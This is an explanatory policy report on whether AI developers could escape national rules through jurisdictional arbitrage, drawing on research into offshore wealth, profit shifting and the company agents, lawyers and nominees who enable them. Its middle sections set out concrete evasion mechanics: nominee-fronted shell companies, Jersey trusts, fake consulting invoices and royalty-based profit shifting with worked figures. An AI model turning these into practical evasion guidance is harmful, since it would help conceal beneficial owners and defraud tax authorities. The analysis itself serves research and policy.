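# Jurisdictional arbitrage and professional enablers as a challenge to national AI regulation

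## What jurisdictional arbitrage is, and which AI rules could be escaped

Jurisdictional arbitrage is the practice of placing an activity, asset or legal entity where the rules are lighter while keeping the benefits of operating elsewhere. The name comes from finance, where an arbitrageur buys a good in one market and sells it for more in another. In *Offshore*, the security scholar Brian Nussbaum (2023) describes an example from shipping. A disproportionate number of large ocean-going ships are registered in Panama and Liberia, although hardly any are run from there, because registration in those countries spares the owners stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. Wealth and company profits similarly move to tax havens, which are jurisdictions that attract foreign money or profits with low tax, secrecy or both. The state a company or asset moves from is its home state, and the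 state it moves to is its host state. Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now have to ask whether the companies that build the most capable systems could avoid their rules in the same way.

Jurisdictional arbitrage is a form of regulatory arbitrage, which Elizabeth Pollman, a law professor, defines in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019) as structuring an activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in laws. Some regulatory arbitrage crosses no border. Uber's, for example, relied on the employment status of its drivers. Facebook's did involve a border. The company had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from Ireland, where corporate tax is low, and then changed its terms of service so that its US headquarters, which faces looser privacy law, would handle the data instead. Pollman uses the case to illustrate a limit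 that she calls bundling. A company can seldom choose one of a country's laws without accepting the others, and laws also come bundled with capital, workers and much else that a company needs. California, for example, has produced a great many technology firms despite its high taxes and costs.

A company that gives up a strict market altogether is not engaging in jurisdictional arbitrage, because it loses the benefits of that market along with the burden of its rules. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a paper on why organisations abandon AI systems or never start them, uses the term "regulatory flight" for a decision not to develop a technology in a region with stricter rules. OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 was closer to regulatory flight than to arbitrage.

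### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Tax has the most developed vocabulary for how such moves relate to the law. Evasion is always illegal. HMRC, the UK tax authority, defines it in *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) as deliberately failing to declare or account for what one owes. Avoidance bends the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes it as staying within the letter of the law but not its spirit. An AI developer would be evading if it hid a training run from a regulator with a right to know about it, and avoiding if it openly carried out the same run in a country with no duty to report it.

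In practice, the line between tax avoidance and tax evasion is hard to find. The United Nations (2014), in a paper on international tax, conceded that people have not always used the two terms precisely or consistently. *Tax avoidance and tax evasion*, by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, argues that the distinction often breaks down because complex cross-border structures rest on readings of the law that no court has tested. Its best evidence is that in 2013 a senior official at one of the Big Four accounting firms told a UK parliamentary committee that the firm would sell a tax scheme even if it saw only a 25% chance of the scheme surviving a court challenge. Such a firm is a professional enabler, an intermediary such as a lawyer, accountant, company agent or broker who knowingly or unknowingly provides services that make evasion or avoidance possible.

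The UK tax gap is the difference between the tax that people and companies should have paid and what they did pay. HMRC estimates that evasion made up 14% of the gap in 2023–24 and avoidance only 1%, or £0.7 billion. Another 12% comes under "legal interpretation", which, as TaxWatch's *Tax fraud gap 2021* explains, means that the taxpayer disputes HMRC's reading of the law. HMRC counts criminal attacks (9%) and the hidden economy (about 5%) separately from evasion. Avoidance and legal interpretation together are therefore a little less than half the size of the three plainly illegal categories. HMRC calls the breakdown illustrative, but a bigger problem is that its definition of avoidance leaves out international arrangements that UK law cannot address, as the National Audit Office's *Tackling the tax gap* (2020) points out. Jurisdictional arbitrage involves just such arrangements, so the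 1% figure is no evidence that offshore avoidance is small.

For AI, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, borrow the word "avoision" for the middle ground. They define it as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its intent, and makes economic sense compared with full compliance. They think the European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, gives companies reason to look for such conduct. They cite estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or 17% on top of development costs. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A company therefore has reason to escape the duties to save money, and to do so lawfully to avoid the fines. This is an argument about incentives, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little documented avoision under the Act, which was still new when they wrote.

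The United States already has a dispute of this kind over remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, tightened its rules in November 2026, it also made assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals by companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

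### How a frontier model is made and sold

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes frontier models as large, general-purpose AI systems that learn from vast datasets and serve many applications. A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable of these models. Making and selling such a model takes several steps, and each can happen in a different country.

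Training AI models requires very large numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia and a few other firms design them, largely in the United States, and contract manufacturers produce them, largely in Taiwan. The chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Because chips are physical goods that pass through distributors and server makers, they can be diverted, meaning sent to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the exporting state.

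The chips go into data centres, buildings with enough electricity and cooling to run them. A developer may own the building or rent capacity from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. The developer's engineers can operate the machines from another continent. A data centre abroad is not in itself a sign of arbitrage. A contributor to a discussion published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on AI, mentions other attractions for American developers, namely the hope of faster construction and a wish to depend less on the politics of a single country.

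In a leading company, hundreds or thousands of researchers and engineers write the software, select the data and supervise the training. During training, a program feeds the model text, images and other material and makes repeated small adjustments to billions of internal numbers so that the model's predictions improve. This can take weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further, on examples of good answers and on scored attempts at tasks, to make it usable for customers. The final numbers, called the model weights, make up the trained model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. If the developer publishes them for anyone to download and run, the model is an open-weight model.

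Most leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models as a service. People type questions into an app, or businesses connect their own software to the model, and a data centre runs the model and sends back the answers. The user need not be in the same country as the servers or the company that signs the contract. That company is often a subsidiary, and the company at the top of its chain of ownership is called the ultimate parent. One model could involve chips from Taiwan, a training run in Texas, engineers in London and a contract signed in Dublin with a customer in São Paulo, even if no one was trying to escape any country's rules.

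### What the rules attach to

What a company would have to move to escape a rule depends on what the rule attaches to. If a duty depends on where the company is registered, registering elsewhere may be enough. If it depends on where the users are, the company has to give them up or disguise its connection with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, compared rules on the use of AI with rules on the model itself and found problems with both. Rules on use fall first on the businesses that adopt AI, though they can still hurt developers by putting customers off. Rules on models often identify powerful models by their training compute, a measure that can quickly go out of date. The main rules in late 2026 also attach to several other things.

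California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates developers. It covers companies whose models pass a threshold of computing power and, according to MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, reserves some duties for those with revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that injures more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers have to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and the law also sets up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and by October New York and Illinois had enacted frontier laws of their own, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026)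 lists which companies to cover among the choices that California faces in implementing such a law. Congress could also override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would do so for three years.

The EU AI Act applies mainly to AI on the European market. It is extraterritorial, meaning that it applies to conduct or companies outside the jurisdiction that made it, and it can cover a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output. Its duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models, kept their original timetable when the EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the National Law Review. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand information, order changes and impose fines, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the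 Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*.

Export controls apply to goods, in this case advanced chips, according to where they are sent. Since 19 November 2026, the US controls have also depended on who rents the chips, wherever the data centre is, and can require a licence if the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. To apply such a rule, suppliers must carry out know-your-customer checks, establishing who a customer is and who controls it before serving it. The same US rule, however, abolished the control category that an earlier administration had created for model weights.

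Rules on services apply to what a system does for, or to, the people who use it. The AI Act imposes transparency duties on providers of systems that interact directly with people and on those who use AI to make deepfakes. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the 2026 amendment did not defer these duties in general and that new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. The heavier obligations on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, will apply from 2 December 2027 under the revised timetable in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

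### Two opposed claims

People in policy debates cite the prediction that AI companies will move, but they draw opposite lessons from it. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and has used the warning to argue against even modest compliance requirements. Tshilidzi Marwala makes a similar prediction in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, March 2026), but concludes that countries should agree on core safety standards and recognise one another's certificates. Marwala names no developer that has moved. Two essays examine the question more fully and reach opposite answers, partly because one considers a service assembled from parts in several countries, while the other considers a whole company trying to escape its own government.

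Nussbaum argues that AI will go offshore as money did. In offshore finance, a trust in Liechtenstein can own a shell company in Jersey, which is a legal entity with little or no staff or activity of its own, used to hold assets or sign contracts. That company controls others in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht and a Miami apartment for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the assets. Nussbaum then imagines a firm that wants to use a text-generating model without safeguards to sway an election in a neighbouring country, and to sell the output to one of the parties, which its home state forbids. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from a firm in Ireland, on training data from a country with weak privacy law, in a data centre leased in Brazil, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. Nussbaum expects lawyers and consultants to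 find such routes because AI, like money, crosses borders almost instantly and is hard to find or seize. Shipowners already use offshore arrangements for ships, which are large and easy to track, so digital assets should be easier still. Nussbaum grants that in 2023 the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expects models to become smaller and cheaper and to spread to less constrained organisations. Nussbaum also expects governments to enlist technology companies in enforcement, much as they enlisted banks against money laundering, and warns that this may not work very well.

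Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety research organisation, argues the opposite about the leading American developers. It considers a company that tries to move beyond the US government's reach because it is unhappy with domestic politics or restrictive federal rules. Renting from American cloud companies would not work, because the government could still enforce its restrictions through them. The company would have to take its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including model weights, out of the country. Redwood argues that the president could block this with existing powers over exports and financial transactions, and probably would. Staff could still leave as individuals with their private money, but Redwood thinks a company that abandoned everything else would lose its competitive position unless it was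 already extremely far ahead. The essay concludes that the major American developers will stay for the foreseeable future, and that they cannot use the threat of leaving as leverage against regulation, as AI companies have tried to do before.

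## How wealth and profits move to tax havens

Nussbaum expects AI to move offshore as money did, so it matters what moves when money goes there. Individuals and multinational companies use different methods. A person hiding wealth has to hide the link between their name and the account. A multinational can publish its whole structure, because it only needs tax authorities to accept that its profits arose in a low-tax country.

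### Hiding wealth behind a chain of owners

Suppose the owner of a French building firm wants to hide €5 million from the tax authority. An adviser registers a shell company in the British Virgin Islands and finds a nominee, someone who acts as its director on paper for a fee. The shell company's shares go into a trust in Jersey, an arrangement in which a trustee legally owns property and manages it for someone else's benefit. The trustee is a Jersey firm, and only a private document names the builder as the beneficiary. The shell company opens an account at a Swiss bank, and the building firm pays €5 million into it for consulting work that nobody did.

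The bank invests the money in American shares and German bonds. The builder does not declare the dividends and interest, and can spend the money by having the shell company buy a holiday home or "lend" some of it back. Issuing the false invoice and not declaring the income are tax evasion. Shell companies, trusts and foreign accounts are each legal on their own, so a bank or company agent can handle one part of the arrangement without seeing a crime.

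A French investigator who hears of the account will find that it belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands. The company's papers lead to the nominee and the Jersey trustee, but only the trustee's files lead to the builder. So the investigator needs help from three jurisdictions, any of which may be slow or unwilling. Ownership registers are meant to shorten this search.

*Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also hold wealth offshore for reasons other than tax. Some want cheaper or better investment services. Others want to get round currency controls or sanctions, or to hide assets from a spouse or business partner. People with the more questionable motives typically combine an offshore account with shell companies, trusts and nominees in several countries.

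Swiss banking data show how easily owners can put a shell company between themselves and their money. In 2005 Swiss banks had to start withholding tax on the interest they paid to residents of the European Union, but a customer could avoid this by transferring the account to a shell company in another financial centre. That year, deposits in Europeans' own names fell sharply, and deposits in the names of owners in financial centres rose by a matching amount. Faye and colleagues assume that much of this money still belonged to Europeans, in which case it had not left the bank. They suspect that Russian owners did something similar between 2015 and 2022, a period of sanctions, when their share of these Swiss deposits fell by two percentage points and that of owners in Cyprus rose by two points.

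### How much wealth is offshore

Economists estimate offshore wealth from a gap in the world's investment statistics. When a French resident holds American shares through a Swiss bank, US statisticians record the shares as foreign-owned. French statisticians, who survey French institutions, miss them, and Swiss statisticians rightly leave them out because no Swiss resident owns them. Countries together therefore report more liabilities to foreigners than assets abroad. Economists correct this gap for known holes in the data, such as the unreported reserves of some central banks, and add an estimate for bank deposits.

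*Who Owns the Wealth in Tax Havens?* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman, 2018) puts offshore household wealth at about 10% of world GDP. The share varied by country, from a few percent of GDP in Scandinavia to about 60% in Gulf countries and some Latin American economies. Faye and colleagues extend the series and estimate offshore wealth at about $13 trillion in 2023, again about 10% of world GDP. The ratio was 2% in 1980, rose steeply over the next two decades and has had no clear trend since. The figure covers deposits, shares, bonds and fund holdings, so it would leave out the yacht and the Miami apartment in Nussbaum's example.

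Switzerland managed almost half of the world's offshore wealth before the 2008 financial crisis and now manages 22%. Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have about 20% each, and Singapore and the United States about 10% each. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) adds that owners in upper-middle-income countries hold a growing share. The note comes from the International Tax Observatory, which took over the work of the EU Tax Observatory in February 2026.

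The total depends heavily on the corrections. For shares alone, the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti finds a gap of $2.8 trillion in 2022, against $5 trillion in the series by Faye and colleagues. They attribute much of the difference to the $1.3 trillion they add for the Cayman Islands, where hedge funds and large Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent are legally based. Checks against national data give mixed results. Americans reported offshore assets worth 9% of US GDP in 2018, more than the estimated 7%, and an Argentine tax amnesty revealed assets worth nearly 15% of GDP, against an estimate of 6%. In Colombia, taxpayers declared somewhat less than the estimate.

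Much offshore wealth is no longer hidden from tax authorities. In 2007–08, owners failed to report some 90–95% of it. Banks in most financial centres now send account details to the owner's home country automatically, and Danish data suggest that only 17% of Danish residents' foreign financial wealth is still hidden. Denmark may be a poor guide to countries with weaker tax administrations. Oxfam estimates that untaxed offshore wealth was about $3.6 trillion in 2024 (Pinner, 2026, *$3.6T Of Untaxed Personal Wealth Held Offshore, Oxfam Says*), which would be a little over a quarter of all offshore wealth in 2023. The richest 0.1% hold about $2.84 trillion of the untaxed wealth (Mealha, 2026, *Untaxed wealth of the top 0.1% eclipses assets of the poorest half*). Because total offshore wealth has held steady, Faye and colleagues conclude that evasion cannot be the main reason for holding wealth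 offshore today, although they allow that the new transparency rules may simply have too many gaps.

### Shifting profits with intellectual property

A multinational can shift profits by having its subsidiaries trade with one another at prices that leave the profit in a low-tax country. A subsidiary in a haven can also lend to the others and collect interest. Or the company can transfer ownership of intangibles, such as patents, trademarks and algorithms, to a haven subsidiary and have the others pay to use them.

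For example, a software company might have all its staff and customers in a country that taxes profits at 25%. It has sales of $1,000 million a year and spends $600 million on wages, offices and servers, so it makes a profit of $400 million and owes $100 million in tax. The company then sets up a subsidiary in a haven with a 5% tax rate, transfers the rights to its software there, and pays the subsidiary a royalty to use software that its own engineers wrote. The company deducts the royalty from its taxable profit at home, and the subsidiary reports it as income in the haven.

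| $ million a year | No royalty | Royalty of 350 | Royalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at home | 400 | 50 | 250 |
| Home tax at 25% | 100 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Profit in the haven | 0 | 350 | 150 |
| Haven tax at 5% | 0 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| Total tax | 100 | 30 | 70 |

With a royalty of $350 million, the group saves $70 million a year. The engineers, servers and customers stay where they were. If the tax authority can show that a fair royalty is only $150 million, the saving falls to $30 million, so both sides have good reason to dispute the amount.

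Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated ones would, a rule called the arm's length principle. This works tolerably well for steel or coffee, which have a market price. It is much harder to apply to a unique piece of software that the company has never licensed to an outsider. Gidron, Wier and Zucman note in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that tax agencies lack the capacity to enforce the principle, and that its meaning is often unclear for intangibles. The subsidiary must also pay a fair price when it first buys the rights, so the company does best to sell them early, before anyone can tell how valuable the software will become. If the rights were worth $20 million at the time of the transfer, the company would pay a one-time tax of at most $5 million on the sale and save up to $70 million every year.

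Digital companies can move profits to a haven without paying royalties to a subsidiary there. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) describes a typical structure in which the haven subsidiary holds the intellectual property and sells directly to customers abroad, as with music subscriptions or ride-sharing. The customers' payments go straight to the haven. Subscriptions to an AI model could work the same way.

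### How much profit companies shift

Tørsløv and colleagues measure profit shifting by comparing foreign-owned companies with local ones inside each haven. In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local companies reported roughly 50 cents. The researchers treat the local ratio as normal, so if foreign companies pay $10 billion in wages and book $80 billion in profit, $5 billion is normal and the other $75 billion counts as shifted. By this measure, shifted profits across the havens totaled $616 billion in 2015, or 36% of the profits multinationals made outside their headquarters countries.

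Tørsløv and colleagues consider whether foreign companies in Ireland are really more profitable than Irish ones because they are larger, do more research or use more machinery. They find that differences in capital can explain no more than a tenth of the excess profitability. When they change all their doubtful assumptions at once, in one direction and then the other, the estimated share of profits shifted to havens ranges from 22% to 43%. A separate check, based on unusually large payments to havens for services, royalties and interest, puts shifted profits at $646 billion.

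Gidron and colleagues extend the series to 2023, when companies shifted $1,038 billion, or 34% of foreign profits. Governments lost about $267 billion, equal to 7.6% of the corporate tax they collected. Wier and Zucman wrote in 2022 that profit shifting had risen relentlessly since the 1980s. In the newer series, the share of profits shifted peaked at 37% in 2016, fell to 31% in 2021 and 2022, and then partly rebounded. US companies account for the whole decline since 2018, when a US reform took effect that cut the federal corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and added rules against shifting. The share of foreign profits they shifted fell from about half in 2018 to 41% in 2023, while the share for companies from other countries rose from 27% to 31%. Gidron and colleagues call this analysis provisional, but the timing suggests that companies shift less when shifting becomes less rewarding.

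Critics argue that such estimates are too high. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argue that researchers misread US official data on foreign subsidiaries. Suppose a US company owns a Dutch holding company, which owns a German factory that earns $100 million. Some official tables count that $100 million as both German and Dutch income, so the Netherlands seems to hold profits that belong to Germany. The Tuck School of Business, in *Rethinking the Magnitude of Profit Shifting*, says that earlier estimates of the yearly tax loss ranged from $80 billion to $280 billion, and that such errors had made the problem look vastly larger than it was.

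Tørsløv and colleagues reply that they use figures for value added, which leave out income that a company receives from its own subsidiaries, rather than the "net income" tables at fault. This seems a good answer to the charge of double counting. It does not fully answer another criticism in *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises*, a later version of Blouin and Robinson's paper, that the data may assign income to the wrong country. US statistics show more American profit in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands than those countries' own statistics do, and Tørsløv and colleagues side with the US figures. If they accepted the havens' data as published, their total would fall by 18%, to $507 billion. They reject that option because the data would then show companies around the world receiving more income from their subsidiaries than the subsidiaries earned. Still, in an earlier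 version of *The Missing Profits of Nations*, they acknowledged that these statistics were at an early stage and needed some guesswork.

The Tax Foundation, a US think tank, objects to the interpretation and describes the results as ordinary tax competition between developed countries, much of it through patent boxes, which are low tax rates that a country openly offers on income from patents and similar assets. It points out that European countries lose 12.2% of their corporate tax revenue on average, but only 3% to havens outside the EU. Tørsløv and colleagues agree that most of the profit goes first to other EU countries, but find that about half of it ends up outside the EU, in places such as Bermuda. The objection is a fair warning against treating all shifted profit as evasion, but it does not show that the profit arose where companies booked it, which matters more to a government trying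 to enforce its rules.

### Investment that passes through empty companies

Foreign direct investment is money that companies put into businesses they own or partly own abroad. Luxembourg, with little more than half a million people, hosted about $4 trillion of it in 2017, similar to the United States. Some foreign direct investment goes into empty shell companies with no link to the local economy, although governments often treat such investment as a sign of new factories and jobs. *What Is Real and What Is Not in the Global FDI Network?* (Damgaard, Elkjaer and Johannesen, 2020) calls this "phantom" investment. According to an article carried by Inter Press Service, these shells hold shares in other companies, lend within their corporate group or manage its intangible assets.

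Only 16 economies published usable figures for investment in such shells. Among them, the larger foreign investment was relative to the economy, the smaller the share of it that was real. In Sweden, foreign investment was about 0.7 times GDP and some 95% of it was real, while in Luxembourg it exceeded 60 times GDP and less than 5% was real. Damgaard and colleagues used this relationship to predict the split between real and phantom investment in all other economies. They estimate that phantom investment reached about $15 trillion in 2017, almost 40% of the global total, up from slightly over 30% in 2009. According to Tax Journal, Luxembourg and the Netherlands host nearly half of it, and ten economies host 85%.

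Predicting a figure for the whole world from 16 economies is shaky, particularly since Luxembourg strongly influences the slope. Damgaard and colleagues therefore also calculate a minimum of $7.4 trillion, which assumes no phantom investment in places that publish no figures, including Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. Some of their other choices make the main estimate cautious. For example, they count a company with any substantial local business as wholly real, however much money merely passes through it.

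They argue that the pattern arises because a small economy can absorb only so many factories and workers but can register any number of empty companies. More recent data also show the two kinds of investment going to different places. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026), from the UN's trade and development body, finds that foreign direct investment grew by 6% in 2025, but by only 4% excluding money that passed through Europe's main financial centres. Transactions in financial centres also explain many of the changes in the ranking of host countries. By contrast, the leading hosts of newly announced projects are large economies and countries with active industrial policies. Data centres contributed most to the growth in the value of those projects.

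### What moves and what stays

These arrangements mainly move legal title and booked profit. The builder's American shares are still stakes in companies that operate in America. Tørsløv and colleagues report that only 8% of the research staff whom US multinationals employed in their foreign subsidiaries in 2014 worked in havens. In the 1960s and 1970s, subsidiaries in havens were no more profitable than those elsewhere, but by 2015 they made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, against 46 cents elsewhere. Foreign companies in Ireland and Puerto Rico do have more buildings and equipment, relative to wages, than local ones, but the difference is far too small to account for their profits.

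For AI, the offshore record is therefore good evidence about only some rules. Profit is unusually easy to move because contracts between related companies largely determine where it arises. If a developer in Texas transferred its model to a subsidiary in Bermuda, its tax bill might fall, but its chips and engineers would still be in Texas and its European users in Europe. Such a transfer helps a developer avoid only rules that depend on who legally owns the model or which company signs the contract, and the US rule on rented chips already takes the signatory's ultimate parent into account.

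Model weights are only partly comparable to patents. When a patent moves to Bermuda, its owner there gains a claim to income, while the inventing and manufacturing continue elsewhere. A copy of the weights is a working product that anyone with enough computing power can run. Moving the weights could therefore move real activity as well as profit, though only to a place with suitable chips and electricity.

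### Why small states gain from being havens

A small state can collect more tax by cutting its rate. Suppose its own companies make $2 billion in profits and pay tax at 25%, which brings in $500 million. If it cuts the rate to 5% and foreign companies respond by booking $50 billion there, it collects $2.6 billion. A large country cannot do the same. If its companies make $1,000 billion, the same cut would cost it $200 billion a year, and it would have to attract another $4,000 billion in profits to break even. That is more than the $3,074 billion that all multinationals made outside their home countries in 2023.

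Tørsløv and colleagues find that havens collect more corporate tax relative to national income than countries with higher rates. Havens may also gain fees and some work for local lawyers and accountants. Shell companies don't need roads, schools or power stations, and it is other governments that lose the revenue. In 2023 Ireland received the most shifted profit, $184 billion, followed by the Netherlands with $164 billion and Singapore with $132 billion.

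Large countries can still profit from secrecy, because they do not have to cut their tax rates to offer it. Faye and colleagues cite research suggesting that depositors moved money to the United States from havens that had joined the automatic exchange of bank information. The United States gives other countries less information than that system requires. But the smallest havens can find the business hard to give up. Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that if profit shifting ended, the profits booked in Malta and Bermuda would fall by as much as 90%.

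## What lawyers, accountants and company agents do in offshore finance

The French builder who hid €5 million relied on an adviser, a company agent, a nominee, a trustee and a bank. Some of their services are much easier to replace than others, which matters to governments that hope to stop offshore evasion by acting against the people who arrange it.

### What each profession supplies

Company agents file the papers and pay the government fee to set up a company, which the customer gets within hours or days for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, describe an industry that ranges from sole traders to wholesalers that look after tens of thousands of companies and sell them through dozens of retailers. Many agents also offer a virtual office and nominees.

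Nominees lend their names to companies so that the owners' names don't appear. Even one nominee can keep an investigator from finding the owner, according to the OECD's 2021 report on financial crime, *Ending the Shell Game*. The agreement between nominee and owner is often private, and the nominee can itself be a company. Jason Sharman told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that most nominee directors are involved in "pretty boring things", but that anyone doing something bad will certainly use one. In December 2009, for example, a search in Bangkok found North Korean arms bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company. New Zealand law required the company to name only a single nominee director, and the people behind the shipment were still unknown when Findley and colleagues described the case in a later book.

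Lawyers write legal opinions explaining why an arrangement is lawful, which clients can use to reassure banks and show to a tax authority that objects. Clients also gain privilege, the right to keep confidential discussions with a lawyer from the authorities. Lawyers draft trust deeds too, and some law firms also act as company agents.

Accountants supply the invoices, accounts and tax returns that make a payment look ordinary, and some falsify them. The OECD describes an American tax preparer who invented business losses and charitable gifts on customers' returns without their knowledge. The customers kept coming back because their refunds were larger than they could get elsewhere.

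Banks provide the account. Without one, the builder's shell company could have owned a house but could not have received or invested the €5 million.

### Complicit, negligent and unwitting enablers

The OECD defines professional enablers as "intermediaries with specialised knowledge who play a specific role" in helping others commit a tax offence, and possibly related financial crimes. Countries differ on how much an enabler must know. According to the OECD's *Frequently asked questions* (2021), some count only the most deliberate conduct, while others include people who have reason to know someone is misusing their services. The OECD also separates promoters, who design and market evasion schemes, from facilitators, who carry out one part of a scheme and may not understand the rest.

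A complicit enabler knows what the client is doing. In one American undercover operation, agents told advisers at an offshore investment firm that they had $2 million from a bank fraud and needed to hide it. The advisers said they did not usually take American clients and suggested that a lawyer in a second haven create a foundation, which would be the firm's client on paper. The agents paid $5,000 for this arrangement, and the advisers invested the money.

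A negligent enabler fails to ask questions that would have exposed the client. An unwitting enabler, such as a bank employee who accepts a good forgery, takes proper care and still helps. The OECD's definition covers people who deliberately avoid finding out (the wilfully blind) and people who could reasonably be expected to know, but not the unwitting. Its report also excludes lawful tax avoidance, which the organisation handles in other work. The definition is therefore too narrow for jurisdictional arbitrage, because a lawyer who moves a contract to a country with lighter rules may defeat the purpose of the rules at home without committing an offence.

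The professions' first defence is that most of this work is lawful. The OECD agrees that most professionals obey the law and help their clients do the same, and Findley and colleagues say that a large majority of shell companies serve legitimate purposes, for instance as holding companies. The case for privilege is that people can get good advice only if they can speak frankly. A client who expects a lawyer to report the conversation may not ask for advice, and may then break a rule without knowing it.

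A state that imposes complicated rules has to let people ask what they mean, which is a strong argument for protecting legal advice with privilege. The argument is weaker when a lawyer registers companies or provides nominees, because an agent with no legal training could do the same work and privilege adds only secrecy. The OECD asks governments to consider whether privilege obstructs investigations, but does not propose abolishing it.

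### Asking company agents for an untraceable company

Court cases are a poor guide to how often professionals are careless, because they cover only the ones who got caught. Findley and colleagues therefore posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 e-mails, most of them in 2010 and 2011, to 3,773 company agents in 182 countries. They asked for a company that would reduce tax, limit liability and preserve confidentiality, and asked what it would cost and which identity documents the agent would need.

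The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to find the beneficial owner of any company. In practice this depends on the agent asking for proof of identity, so the researchers counted a reply as fully compliant only if it requested a certified copy of an official photo document, usually a passport. They varied the e-mails at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. In other versions, the consultant seemed linked to corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the FATF's rule or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

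Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. In the international sample, 8.4% of all e-mails led to an offer of an untraceable company, so the researchers calculated that a customer would have to approach about 12 agents, on average, to get one such offer.

Agents in havens were stricter than those in rich countries. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that a customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in havens to find one willing to set up an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and only about 10 in OECD countries. American agents were among the least strict. Most ignored the researchers' e-mails, but 41.5% of those who replied asked for no identity documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 agents in a separate US sample asked for certified ones.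 Agents in Delaware, Nevada and Wyoming, who sell the most companies to foreigners, were especially lax.

Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* gives results for different customers in the international sample, and they show that agents paid little attention to risk.

| Type of e-mail | No reply | Refused | Certified ID | Weaker ID | No ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk country | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
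| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Offer to pay extra | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

A consultant on government procurement from a very corrupt country was as likely to get an offer with no questions asked as a consultant from Norway. Agents were more careful about possible terrorists, though mainly by not replying. Findley and colleagues stress that fewer agents asked for certified documents when the customer offered extra money, but fewer also offered a company without asking for any documents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents will sell anonymity for extra money. Reminding agents of the rules made no clear difference overall.

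The experiment recorded only what agents asked for by e-mail, and some might have demanded more before completing a sale. To check whether silence was a polite refusal, the researchers sent a harmless inquiry to agents who had never answered. The vast majority ignored that too, which suggests that their earlier silence was usually not a refusal.

Official ratings of countries are a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) compared the behaviour of 1,639 agents in 176 countries with the FATF's grades for the countries' laws. The grade on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what agents did, and two other relevant grades explained almost none. Agents in havens became more careful when an e-mail invoked international law, while agents elsewhere responded little.

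Foreign pressure probably explains much of the havens' good showing. Rich countries and international bodies pressed havens to tighten their laws, and by 2010 many havens had stricter rules on paper than most large economies. Findley, Gullo and colleagues find that agents in places with stricter laws tended to be more careful, though the relationship is loose, and agents in the United States were far less careful than its laws would predict. An agent who collects a client's passport does not necessarily share it with foreign tax inspectors.

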